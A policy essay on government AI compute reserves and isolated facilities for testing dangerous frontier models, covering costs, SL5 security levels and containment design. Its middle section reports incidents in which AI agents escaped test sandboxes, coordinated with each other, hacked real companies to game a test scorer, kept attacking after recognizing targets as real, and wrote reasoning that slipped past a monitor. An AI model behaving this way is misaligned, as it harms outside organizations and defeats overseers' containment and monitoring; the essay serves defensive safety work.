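In October 2026 National Compute, a new company that combines computing power from several providers, planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the Genesis Mission, the federal program that applies AI to science. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing Politico, compares the company's planned network to an electricity grid. Customers could buy computing as they need it, reserve capacity for large projects or connect their own machines. The company aimed for 2 gigawatts by 2030 and had so far allocated 750 megawatts.

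On 8 October, the White House announced donations worth $2.4 billion from 11 companies. The list in MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* doesn't include National Compute, but it includes a $100 million pledge from AMP, which may be National Compute's donation under another name. In July, the Energy Department had already announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, some of it in computing credits.

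At $8.50 an hour, $100 million would pay for 10,000 B200s for about 49 days. That would be a respectable reserve if the government could use all of it at once, but credits don't guarantee that machines will be available. The Vanguard USA also pointed out that the White House didn't explain how the companies calculated the credits' dollar values. If a company values its credits at list price, the donation costs it much less than the headline figure.

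Amazon Web Services will provide up to $50 million in credits over three years to researchers whose proposals it selects. That is a sensible way to support science, but a team facing a cyberattack can't wait for a selection process. Even the full amount averages about $17 million a year, which would rent 10,000 B200 GPUs for only about eight days.

Pooling can still be useful without donations. A pool with many providers is less likely to fail completely when one has an outage, and agencies need only one account and one contract. But National Compute plans to include chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google, and software written for one often needs changes before it runs well on another. A team should use an exercise to find out which changes it needs before an epidemic. Classified work would be the hardest to pool, since every provider would need its own approval.

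Donations worked in 2020 because the research was public and companies wanted to help. A government could get more from the same goodwill by asking companies to promise fast access in an emergency. For example, a company could offer 2,000 accelerators within six hours of a declared emergency, for up to two weeks. At Nebius's B200 rate, that would be worth about $5.7 million, but it would be more useful in a crisis than $100 million in credits at some unspecified time.

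### The cost of 10,000 accelerators

To compare the four designs, suppose the government wants 10,000 Blackwell-class accelerators for 18 days a year. The calculations use the figures above: $20,000 a year to own and run each accelerator, $8.50 an hour to rent one, a 60% handover for shared machines, and a 10% retainer for commercial ones.

| Design | Time to start | Secret work | Annual cost | Keeping up with new chips |
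|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle government machines | minutes, if staff have tested them | yes, on a classified site | about $200 million, or $300 million if replaced every three years | the government buys replacements |
| Shared government machines | minutes to a day | only on classified hosts, which are busy | about $60 million, plus delays to research | regular users push for upgrades |
| Commercial machines under contract | minutes to hours for open work, longer for secret work | only in halls approved in advance | about $37 million for use and $71 million for the retainer, plus security | the company replaces them |
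| Pooled or donated machines | hours to days, with no guarantee | rarely | little or nothing, up to the rental price | the provider replaces them |

The starting times are estimates, and nobody should rely on them until an exercise has tested them.

Sharing government machines compares surprisingly well on cost. If 60% of the shared accelerators can be handed over, a reserve of 10,000 requires a total of about 16,700, of which the government adds about 2,800. Commercial machines would be cheaper only if the retainer fell below about 3% of the hourly rate. But this price assumes that agencies already own the other 13,900 accelerators and that those are modern enough for the job. The Energy Department's largest supercomputers have tens of thousands of accelerators each, so sharing is feasible for simulations. These supercomputers may be a poor choice for running the newest commercial AI models,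 which developers mostly prepare for the chips in their own data centers.

The ranking also depends on how often crises occur. If the government needed the machines for 180 days a year, renting them would cost $367 million before any retainer, far more than owning them. The classified networks that struggled in 2026 are in this position because analysts use them every day. These networks need ordinary capacity, and calling it a reserve makes the budget unclear.

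### The dispute over stockpiling

OpenAI's letter and the Pentagon's $29.5 billion request both call for capacity that the government controls. The strongest argument for this is that classified work currently can't be done anywhere else. Control also protects the government against a provider that has no spare capacity or, as the Pentagon feared with Anthropic, is unwilling to provide it. An order under the Defense Production Act could force a cloud company to make room for the government, but it couldn't make an ordinary building suitable for classified work.

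Carroll argues against filling classified data centers with enough chips for a sudden surge. She warns that the chips would sit idle between crises, that the government would duplicate what private investors are already building, and that its purchases would raise prices for other buyers. She adds that even a large stockpile might not be enough in a war with China.

Her point about idle machines is convincing for a true stockpile, as the cost per crisis day shows. It applies less to the Pentagon's plan, since analysts would use those data centers every day.

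Security rules weaken the argument that a government data center would duplicate private ones. Carroll cites an estimated $320 billion of investment in AI hardware in 2025, but she explains that the rules keep classified work out of nearly all of it. Until somebody changes the rules or certifies the buildings, a government data center would add capacity that classified work can use.

Whether government purchases would raise chip prices depends on their size. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on national security, reported in May that five large technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion that year, mostly in AI infrastructure. Ten thousand B200s at $40,000 each would cost $400 million, less than 0.1% of that and too little to affect prices. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion is about 4%, which could raise prices because CNAS also found that chip manufacturing was starting to limit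 how fast companies could expand. When factories can't produce more, government purchases leave fewer chips for other customers.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether software can safely replace walls and guards. Carroll's best evidence is that Google Cloud already uses software controls to protect sensitive government information. But that information is unclassified, and a leak of war plans would be much worse. She concedes that such controls aren't foolproof and expects them to improve. They may well, but attackers will also get better. The break-in at Hugging Face came three months after her article, and an enemy with a model like OpenAI's would look for flaws in the software that separates the Pentagon's data from the cloud company's other customers.

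For now this favors certifying buildings in advance, at least for the most secret work. Carroll's approach could start with less sensitive jobs, such as retraining a logistics model on data that will be out of date in a month. A leak of that data a year later would do little damage.

The Army is trying a compromise between owning and renting. It plans to lease base land to private companies, which would build and run commercial data centers there and give the Army computing power in exchange. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that the Army had conditionally selected developers for Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. By 30 November the Army was seeking proposals at nine installations, according to *Army Opens Military Bases to Commercial AI Data Centers* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

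These sites would already be on guarded land, and private investors would pay for the chips. They could serve as a reserve if the leases let the Army take over more of the machines in an emergency and required at least one hall to meet the standards for classified work. The Army could then test this by having an operator clear the hall, run a classified job, wipe the machines and return them to their customers. The test would show whether the process takes two days or two months, which anyone setting a sensible retainer would need to know.

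## Why dangerous models are tested in isolation

A hall that the military has approved for classified work could also house tests of unreleased AI models. Testers have four reasons to want such isolation. A model under test may attack computers outside the test. Testers often need a version without its usual safeguards, which could do a lot of harm if someone copied it. Thieves may want the weights of any strong unreleased model. Some tests also use secret material, such as facts about nuclear weapons.

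Until 2026, the first reason rested mostly on hypothetical cases. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations during tests.

### How a test can spill over

To measure how well a model can hack, testers give it tools and many hours to break into an imaginary company. If the task turns out to be impossible, perhaps because the target is offline, a persistent model keeps looking for other ways to get credit for breaking in. If its machine can reach the internet, some of those ways involve attacking real companies, and the model could try them with no goal beyond passing the test.

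Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce this behavior because they favor persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Developers also run them many thousands of times, so even rare behavior will probably turn up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It believed that its sandboxes kept the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

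The agents got online on 8 July. Over the next five days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took over a cloud application run by another company's customer. By 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

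METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't built the check they were trying to get around, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

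METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. The main facts are still fairly secure, because OpenAI's own account agrees with them even though it is unflattering to the company. The two accounts differ slightly on motive, since OpenAI puts more weight on agents searching for solutions online, but in both the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

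Impossible tasks made this much more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed with each other. Removing impossible tasks would help, but it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable until somebody exploits it, so a difficult hacking test will usually contain some.

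OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym and locked away the research model's weights. It now requires two independent layers of network isolation for risky work. Whenever it tests its stronger models with tools, software must monitor their written reasoning. If this software raises a serious alert, staff must pause the run unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

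OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. In each case, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information on a mock network, in an exercise built by the testing firm Irregular. Anthropic thought the network was offline and told the models so in their instructions, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it was connected to the internet.

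| Model | Harm to real organizations | What happened when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to abandon the task but had no way to do so |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and user data from a company and deleted records | Its reasoning identified the company as real, and it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Its reasoning returned to the claim that everything was simulated |
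| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | It stopped |

The three incidents Anthropic found in July involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 it searched. At that rate, a developer that did 100,000 runs would have about a 99% chance of at least one attack on a real organization. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs repeated the same exercise and the rate would be different on a network that was really offline. But it shows why testers can't assume attacks will be too rare to worry about.

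Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgment in September after rerunning the Mythos 5 test from various points with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

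Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the attacks. The software that blocks actions as they happen caught them reliably, but another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. This is a good argument for a barrier that works regardless of what the model writes. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the networks had been offline as intended.

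The company halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs. It later let outside testers resume under new rules. The testers' networks must normally have no internet access, and the testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task is solvable and use live monitoring that ends a run if the model goes outside the permitted targets.

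Other developers and testers have had trouble too. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model alongside the one at Hugging Face, and an attempted attack by Mythos 5 while UK AISI was testing it with live internet access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, though many were presumably less serious than a break-in.

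An air gap would have kept the agents away from outside companies both in OpenAI's case, where the barrier failed, and in Anthropic's, where there was no barrier. It wouldn't necessarily have protected OpenAI's own cluster, so a testing site should share as little as possible with the owner's other computers.

### Versions without safeguards

Developers protect a released model in two ways. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, which builds the refusals into its weights, and they run separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it could have written one, so they ask the developer to switch off the filters and sometimes to remove the trained refusals too.

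This makes the test more informative, but it also makes the model more dangerous. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that its customers get. OpenAI ran these preliminary experiments itself, after the fact, but Anthropic's results are consistent with them. The filters on one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three attacks that the company found in July.

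A criminal could exploit a reduced-safeguard version of a model without copying it. Outside testers often reach such a version over the internet with a digital key, and anyone who steals the key can use the model until someone cancels the key. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used up a substantial amount of paid access, according to METR (2026). That key only worked for public models. With a key to an unfiltered hacking model, the attackers could have used that access to attack hospitals.

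If thieves steal a model's weights, it matters less whether they take the reduced-safeguard version or the ordinary one. The filters run as separate programs on the developer's servers, so stolen weights come without them. Thieves can remove most of the trained refusals with a fairly small amount of extra training, a step that a reduced-safeguard copy saves them. The case for isolating these copies is therefore strongest while testers are using them, when a stolen key or an escaped agent can do harm immediately.

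### Stolen weights

A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the weights of a trillion-parameter model, about a terabyte, in about 13 minutes. Training the model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief could run the copy for years, and the developer couldn't disable it. A hostile government could use a stolen copy to search for flaws in power grids before the grids' defenders have access to the same model.

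Isolation slows the theft of a model. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, which gives guards a chance to notice. If there is no connection, a thief has to carry a drive out of the building.

Attackers target organizations that test AI models. In May 2026, METR saw attackers systematically probing its public systems, and they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and calls the episode a near miss. Anthropic says its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

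Preventing theft is an odd reason to build a government facility, though, because copying the weights there creates a second place to steal them from. Suppose the weights have a 2% chance of being stolen from the developer's site in a given year. Adding a government site with the same security would raise the total chance to about 4%. Adding one with a 0.1% chance would raise it to 2.1%. Good security at the government site limits the added risk but doesn't reduce the risk at the developer's site, which a sensible thief would still try first. A government that pays for SL5 at its own site should therefore ask how well the developer protects the original.

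### Secret test material

To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, officials have to ask it detailed questions and compare its answers with the correct ones, which are secret. The questions can be secret too, because they reveal which problems weapon designers find difficult.

A spy who saw the model's answers and whether each was marked right or wrong could learn a lot, even without seeing the official solution. If each mark rules out half of the remaining possibilities, ten marks are enough to pick one design out of about a thousand.

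Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never had access to government files. A model that derived a correct design from published physics could therefore create classified information on a company's ordinary server.

The classified test questions pass through whatever machine runs the model, so that machine and its drives and logs have to be classified too. The model's weights therefore have to be brought to the classified site. Answering questions doesn't change the weights, so the developer's copy stays unclassified. But if the testers train their copy on classified documents, to see how much a spy with partial knowledge could gain from the model, the new weights may contain secrets and can never leave the site.

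This is the clearest of the four reasons for a government facility. A developer could add more barriers or better guards to its own site, but it would still need the government's permission to hold nuclear secrets.

### The comparison with biology laboratories

Biologists sort their laboratories into four safety levels. At the highest, used for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear suits with their own air supply, lower air pressure inside the laboratory makes any leak flow inward, and everything that leaves is treated with filters and heat. Each layer is there in case another fails. OpenAI came to the same view after July, writing that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

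Containment has also failed at biological laboratories. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-containment site at Pirbright in England and infected animals on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains. The organizations on the site had known for years that the drains needed work but hadn't agreed on who should pay for it. Similarly, neither Anthropic nor Irregular made sure that the test network was offline.

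The comparison fails in an important way because a virus doesn't look for a way out. It escapes through a broken pipe or an infected worker, and engineers can list most of these routes in advance. OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses, shared what they found and tried again. A barrier that would contain a virus for decades might contain a model that is good at hacking for only a few days, so testers have to keep attacking their own barriers with the best models they have.

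Biologists also usually know roughly how dangerous a virus is before they choose a laboratory, while testers run a model partly to find out how dangerous it is. When biologists don't know, they start at a high containment level and relax the rules later. Testers could do the same with a new model, though they would take some unnecessary precautions with models that turn out to be harmless.

And a laboratory can keep its virus in a freezer between experiments. A developer usually has its new model at work all day.

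### Models already in use before the test

A developer may use a model for weeks before outside testers receive it. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models do much of the company's research and engineering, and that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in its products. A model doing this work has access to company code and tools, so it could attack something or plant a flaw before outside testing begins.

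The Hugging Face case shows the same problem earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's agents first left messages for each other on 12 May and first got around the internet restrictions on 26 May, both during training. A government facility testing the finished model could not have prevented this. It probably wouldn't have received the model at all, because pre-deployment evaluation covers models that a developer plans to release, and OpenAI did not plan to release this one.

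This objection is largely correct. A facility with a few hundred accelerators is too small to train a frontier model, so developers have to isolate training themselves. A government could require a short isolated test before employees start using a new model, but testing every version would cause long delays. If a developer produced a new internal version every two weeks and the test took five days, its staff would spend over a third of their time waiting for the latest version. It would be more practical to test only versions considerably stronger than the last, including those the developer doesn't plan to release.

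A later test in isolation is still useful. Employees mostly ask a model to write code or analyze data, while hacking testers tell it to attack something, often with its filters off. Months of harmless office work are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a hacking test. Release also expands access from a few thousand employees to millions of strangers, some of whom will want to misuse the model.

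### Whether developers can isolate models themselves

Developers already have the model weights, the accelerators and the engineers who know the system. They can disconnect a test network as well as a government can, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their rules considerably since July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI didn't connect the July attack to its own agents until the 20th, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

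Anthropic took even longer. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives wrote to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the attacks. Anthropic has since disclosed the January case, which it found in August, about seven months later.

These failures are a strong reason for outside checks, but a weaker reason to move every test to a government building. The engineers at OpenAI had the information and misjudged it, and government engineers could do the same. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by UK AISI, which is a government body.

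Outside inspection would be cheaper than a new facility. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. An inspector with that access could try to reach the internet from a test machine before each round of tests, which takes minutes and might have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. But METR is there by invitation, and it acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. Inspectors with legal authority could be blunter because they would not need an invitation.

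A developer's own isolated network is probably good enough for most hacking tests if someone independent checks it. A government needs its own site for tests that involve secret material. It also has good reason to use one when a bad result would cost the developer a lot of money, since a company that runs the test can influence how hard the testers try.

### Tests that don't need the weights

Many tests don't require the tester to have the model's weights. For example, testers can use the developer's interface, with the filters off if the developer agrees, to find out whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens.

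Even hacking tests can work this way, with the weights on the developer's servers and the model's commands running on a mock network at the tester's site. Anthropic's new rules allow that network only one outside connection, to the model. This setup protects other companies fairly well and avoids making another copy of the weights. It is less secure than an air gap because the connection could be misconfigured or attacked.

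Testers need the weights, or very deep access to them, for a few kinds of work. They may want to retrain the model to find out what a thief could turn it into, or examine its internal calculations, as Anthropic did when it tried to check whether Mythos 5's claims about a simulation matched what was happening inside the model. They also need the model on their own machines when they have questions they can't send to a company.

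Despite this objection, a government still needs an isolated facility, but it can be a smaller one. The government could run ordinary tests on the developers' servers and save its secure accelerators for tests that can't run anywhere else.

### Models whose weights will be published

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Criminals can then run the models without filters on their own machines. Guarding the weights for a month before release may look pointless, since a thief could wait and download them.

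The month is useful if the test can change the decision to publish. A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall published weights, so a test before publication is the last chance to prevent misuse. Testing in isolation therefore arguably matters more for models whose weights are due to be published than for those that stay on a company's servers. If the developer will publish the weights whatever the result, protecting them from theft only delays when others get them.

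Delaying the release of a model's weights can still help defenders. Suppose testers find that a model can break into a common type of hospital software. In a month, the manufacturer could write a fix and get most hospitals to install it. Testing the model offline also matters as much as it would for any other model, because an agent that breaks into a company during the test does harm even if the developer plans to publish the weights next month.

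OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones with published weights, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If that takes six months, strict secrecy around a similar model would give governments about six months to prepare, and they would have to use that time to repair software.

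## How an isolated testing facility works

A model would typically stay at an isolated testing facility for a few weeks. The developer sends the weights on an encrypted drive, and testers run the model on the facility's own accelerators. At the end they destroy their copy and release a report.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft versions of many of the rules that an isolated testing facility would need. The rules are mostly meant for a developer that uses AI to automate its own research, so a government testing site would have to adapt them. The design puts the model's weights, and the accelerators that use them, in a small inner zone surrounded by a larger network. Neither has a connection to the outside. At a testing site, the model would run in the inner zone and send its commands to mock targets in the outer network.

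### Bringing the weights in

A reduced-safeguard version of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 1,000 GB and fits on a single drive. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one digit of the file. It then encrypts the weights and sends the key separately, so anyone who steals the drive in transit gets only scrambled data.

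After staff decrypt the weights in the inner zone, they compute the fingerprint again. If it differs from the developer's, the drive is faulty or someone has tampered with the model.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the developer sent the right model. A developer worried about a bad result could send a weaker model, and its fingerprint would still match. Testers can ask for the ordinary version too and check that both versions score about the same on harmless tasks, such as mathematics. They can also keep the ordinary version's fingerprint so an inspector can compare it with the fingerprint of the model the developer later releases.

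The developer also has to send the software that runs the model. This software is riskier than the weights because it can contain malicious code. Staff examine it on a separate staging machine and sign it digitally if they approve it. Accelerators in the inner zone run only signed software.

Thiergart and colleagues also want staff to screen incoming data for threats such as hidden instructions meant to mislead an AI model. They concede that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers. The risk is smaller for a testing site than for a developer because a testing site brings in far less data.

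### Loading the model

Two people have to approve loading the weights, and each holds only part of the key, so neither can decrypt them alone. This guards against an employee who is dishonest, careless or under threat. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a similar rule at the National Security Agency, which began requiring two people to sign off on high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its files.

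Ideally, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer can't read them. Engineers call this confidential computing, and Anthropic has published design principles for running models this way. Current chips don't do it well enough for SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor to keep their memory private, and chipmakers don't claim to protect against someone who physically attacks the chip. For now, the facility has to rely on guards and locks to protect the weights where the chips can't.

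If each accelerator has 192 GB of memory, one copy of the model needs at least six. Six accelerators hold 1,152 GB, which leaves 152 GB for the text that the agents are working on. A long task might take up 20 GB per agent, though this is an assumption and the real number varies a lot between models. At 20 GB each, six accelerators could run seven agents at once. Eight accelerators would leave 536 GB, enough for 26 agents, so it makes sense to use eight per copy. A cluster of 128 accelerators would then hold 16 copies and run 416 agents at a time.

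### Running the tests

In a hacking test, software creates a fresh virtual machine for each agent, gives the agent its task, and deletes the machine when the run ends. Deleting the machine also removes anything the agent left behind, including hidden programs and notes to other agents. Machines for different runs shouldn't share storage or a network, because OpenAI's agents used shared systems to coordinate in 2026.

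The agent needs something to attack, so the testers build a mock company with its own email, website and staff accounts. They also simulate the outside services that a hacker would use, such as the public libraries where programmers download code. If the agent publishes malicious code, the code goes to a fake library that no real programmer uses, and the testers learn that the agent was willing to publish it.

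Behavior tests examine what a model does when it has a chance to break the rules. Testers might give the model an impossible task, leave a fake administrator password where the model will find it, and see whether the model uses it. They can repeat the test with clearer instructions to find out whether the model misunderstood the original instructions or ignored them.

Testers who study the model's internal calculations have to work in the inner zone, where Thiergart and colleagues ban writing and running code on the spot. Each new experiment needs its own review and signature, so work that takes an afternoon at a developer could take days.

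The facility records every command and all the text the model writes. The log goes to a machine that accepts new entries but can't change old ones, so neither an agent nor an employee can erase evidence of what they did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not keep up with the volume of data in AI systems. This is a serious problem for traffic between accelerators, but the agents' text is tiny by comparison, so a testing site can keep all of it.

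One person should be able to stop a test, even though loading the model takes two people. A false alarm would only waste some testing time. The emergency switch should cut the power or physically disconnect the test network, so that it works even if an agent has taken over the software. The test should also stop automatically if the logging fails, because nobody would know what the agents did after that.

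### What may leave

Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the inner zone. At 1 megabit a second, copying a 1,000 GB model would take about 93 days, and a compressed copy half the size would take about 46. If the model stays for only three weeks, a thief can't get a full copy of either size out through that link, even if nobody notices the attempt.

Of the 32 experts RAND (2024) interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights*, some thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought that they don't work and would seriously hamper legitimate use. The objection about legitimate use is strong for a company with millions of customers but weak for a testing site. If each of the 128 accelerators generates 200 tokens a second, the rate used earlier for a large model, the cluster generates 25,600 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.8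 megabits a second, just under the limit.

A cluster of 512 accelerators would need a connection of about 3.3 megabits a second, which is fast enough for a thief to copy the weights in 28 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers cross the boundary. Testers who need the reasoning could read it in the inner zone.

A limit on how fast data can leave the building doesn't protect small secrets, because a password or the answer to a question about nuclear weapons would get out in a fraction of a second. People therefore have to review whatever leaves. They can't review everything the model writes. In four and a half days, it would produce about 10 billion tokens on the 128 accelerators, and it would take one person about 280 years of full-time reading to finish them, so testers have to search the transcripts with software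 and release a short report with scores, methods and a few excerpts.

An expert on the secret material should check the report. The developer could check it for trade secrets but shouldn't be able to change the findings.

With a full air gap, staff carry the report out on paper or on a new drive. Some designs use a one-way link, or data diode, which has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. An outgoing diode can send logs to a security team elsewhere without giving an attacker a way to send commands in. An incoming diode can deliver software updates without letting secrets out. A diode is still a network connection, but it is much harder to misuse than an ordinary cable.

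### Deleting the model

Staff first destroy the encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. They then switch off the accelerators to clear their memory, and shred the drives. Two people check each drive's serial number against a list made the day the model arrived, and someone from the developer can watch.

This shows that the known copies are gone, but nobody can prove that no others exist, so the developer has to rely on the log of who decrypted the weights and on the limit on outgoing data. The testers keep the fingerprint so that, if the developer disputes the results, the testers can ask for the model again and confirm that it's the same one.

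### The building and its staff

Thiergart and colleagues borrow their building rules from the rooms in which American officials read the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors, so that a stranger can't slip in behind an employee. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the secrets. No one may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Small gadgets warrant strict rules because, according to RAND, a USB cable that anyone can buy for $180 can provide full remote control of a computer.

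Computers also give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with the calculation they are doing. An eavesdropper with good equipment can learn something from both, so the facility needs shielded walls and its own power conditioning. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards rarely require enough of this protection outside classified sites, so a government converting a commercial hall would probably have to rebuild part of it.

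Separate power and cooling also help to close overlooked network connections. Cooling systems contain small computers, which the manufacturer may monitor over the internet. If one of them shares a network with the test machines, there is no air gap. The American Security Project adds that this equipment comes from a few vendors whose suppliers are hard to trace. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression when several secure rooms share them.

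Two cleared people must be present in the secure area and escort everyone else. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten people at 35 hours each. That would be a third to a half of CAISI's current staff, not counting the people who design tests.

Most testers could still work in ordinary offices. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that SL5 rules would affect only the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models. Someone who writes test questions or analyzes scores usually doesn't need to be near the weights.

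### Air gaps and filtered connections

A filtered connection lets through only approved traffic, such as requests to one developer's servers. It is cheaper and more convenient than an air gap, but less secure.

Nevo said in 2025 that there was no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers couldn't extract its weights. A site that holds the weights and aims for SL5 therefore needs an air gap. If the weights stay with the developer, the testing site doesn't have to protect them, and a filtered connection may be enough.

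| Test | Full air gap | Filtered connection to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a mock company | yes | yes |
| Questions about pathogens that aren't secret | yes | yes |
| Questions that contain nuclear secrets | yes, at a classified site | no |
| Retraining the model or studying its internals | yes | only with unusually deep access to the developer's systems |
| Tasks on live websites | no, only on saved copies | only if testers also open a route to those sites |
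| Comparing a new version every day | slow, since each one arrives on a drive | yes |

An air gap can also make a test less realistic. For most hacking tests, the filtered connection is a reasonable choice if someone checks before every run that the mock company's network can't reach anything else.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by skill and resources, then asked its experts what it would take to stop each group from stealing a model's weights. The measures for each group form a security level, which includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND also listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to military takeover.

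| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | access logs, a second step when logging in |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal gangs and disloyal employees | tightly controlled access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
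| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

State hackers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop. They reserve operations of the kind that SL5 should stop for a handful of targets. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to the work of 1,000 experts for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

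Independent layers of security help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer fails 30% of the time, two layers both fail 9% of the time, but eight all fail only about once in 15,000 attempts. These figures hold only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. If the same administrator's password opens all eight, an attacker who obtains it can get through every layer.

SL5 also requires staff to put security ahead of keeping the machines running. If a server breaks during a test, nobody may plug in an outside laptop to find the fault. The resulting delay is usually acceptable at a testing site.

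These levels are useful for planning, but they come from expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the bottom of the scale than the top. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

SL5 is also designed mainly to stop thieves. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that a model might try to copy itself out or sabotage research, and they expect many of the same defenses to help, but their draft has no measures specifically for this. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) recommends that designers start from the losses they need to prevent instead of from a list of attacks. For a testing site, those losses would include an agent attacking a real hospital. They would also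 include a wrong test result that leads to the release of a dangerous model, which could happen even at a site that meets every SL5 rule.

### Progress toward SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national effort to achieve it.

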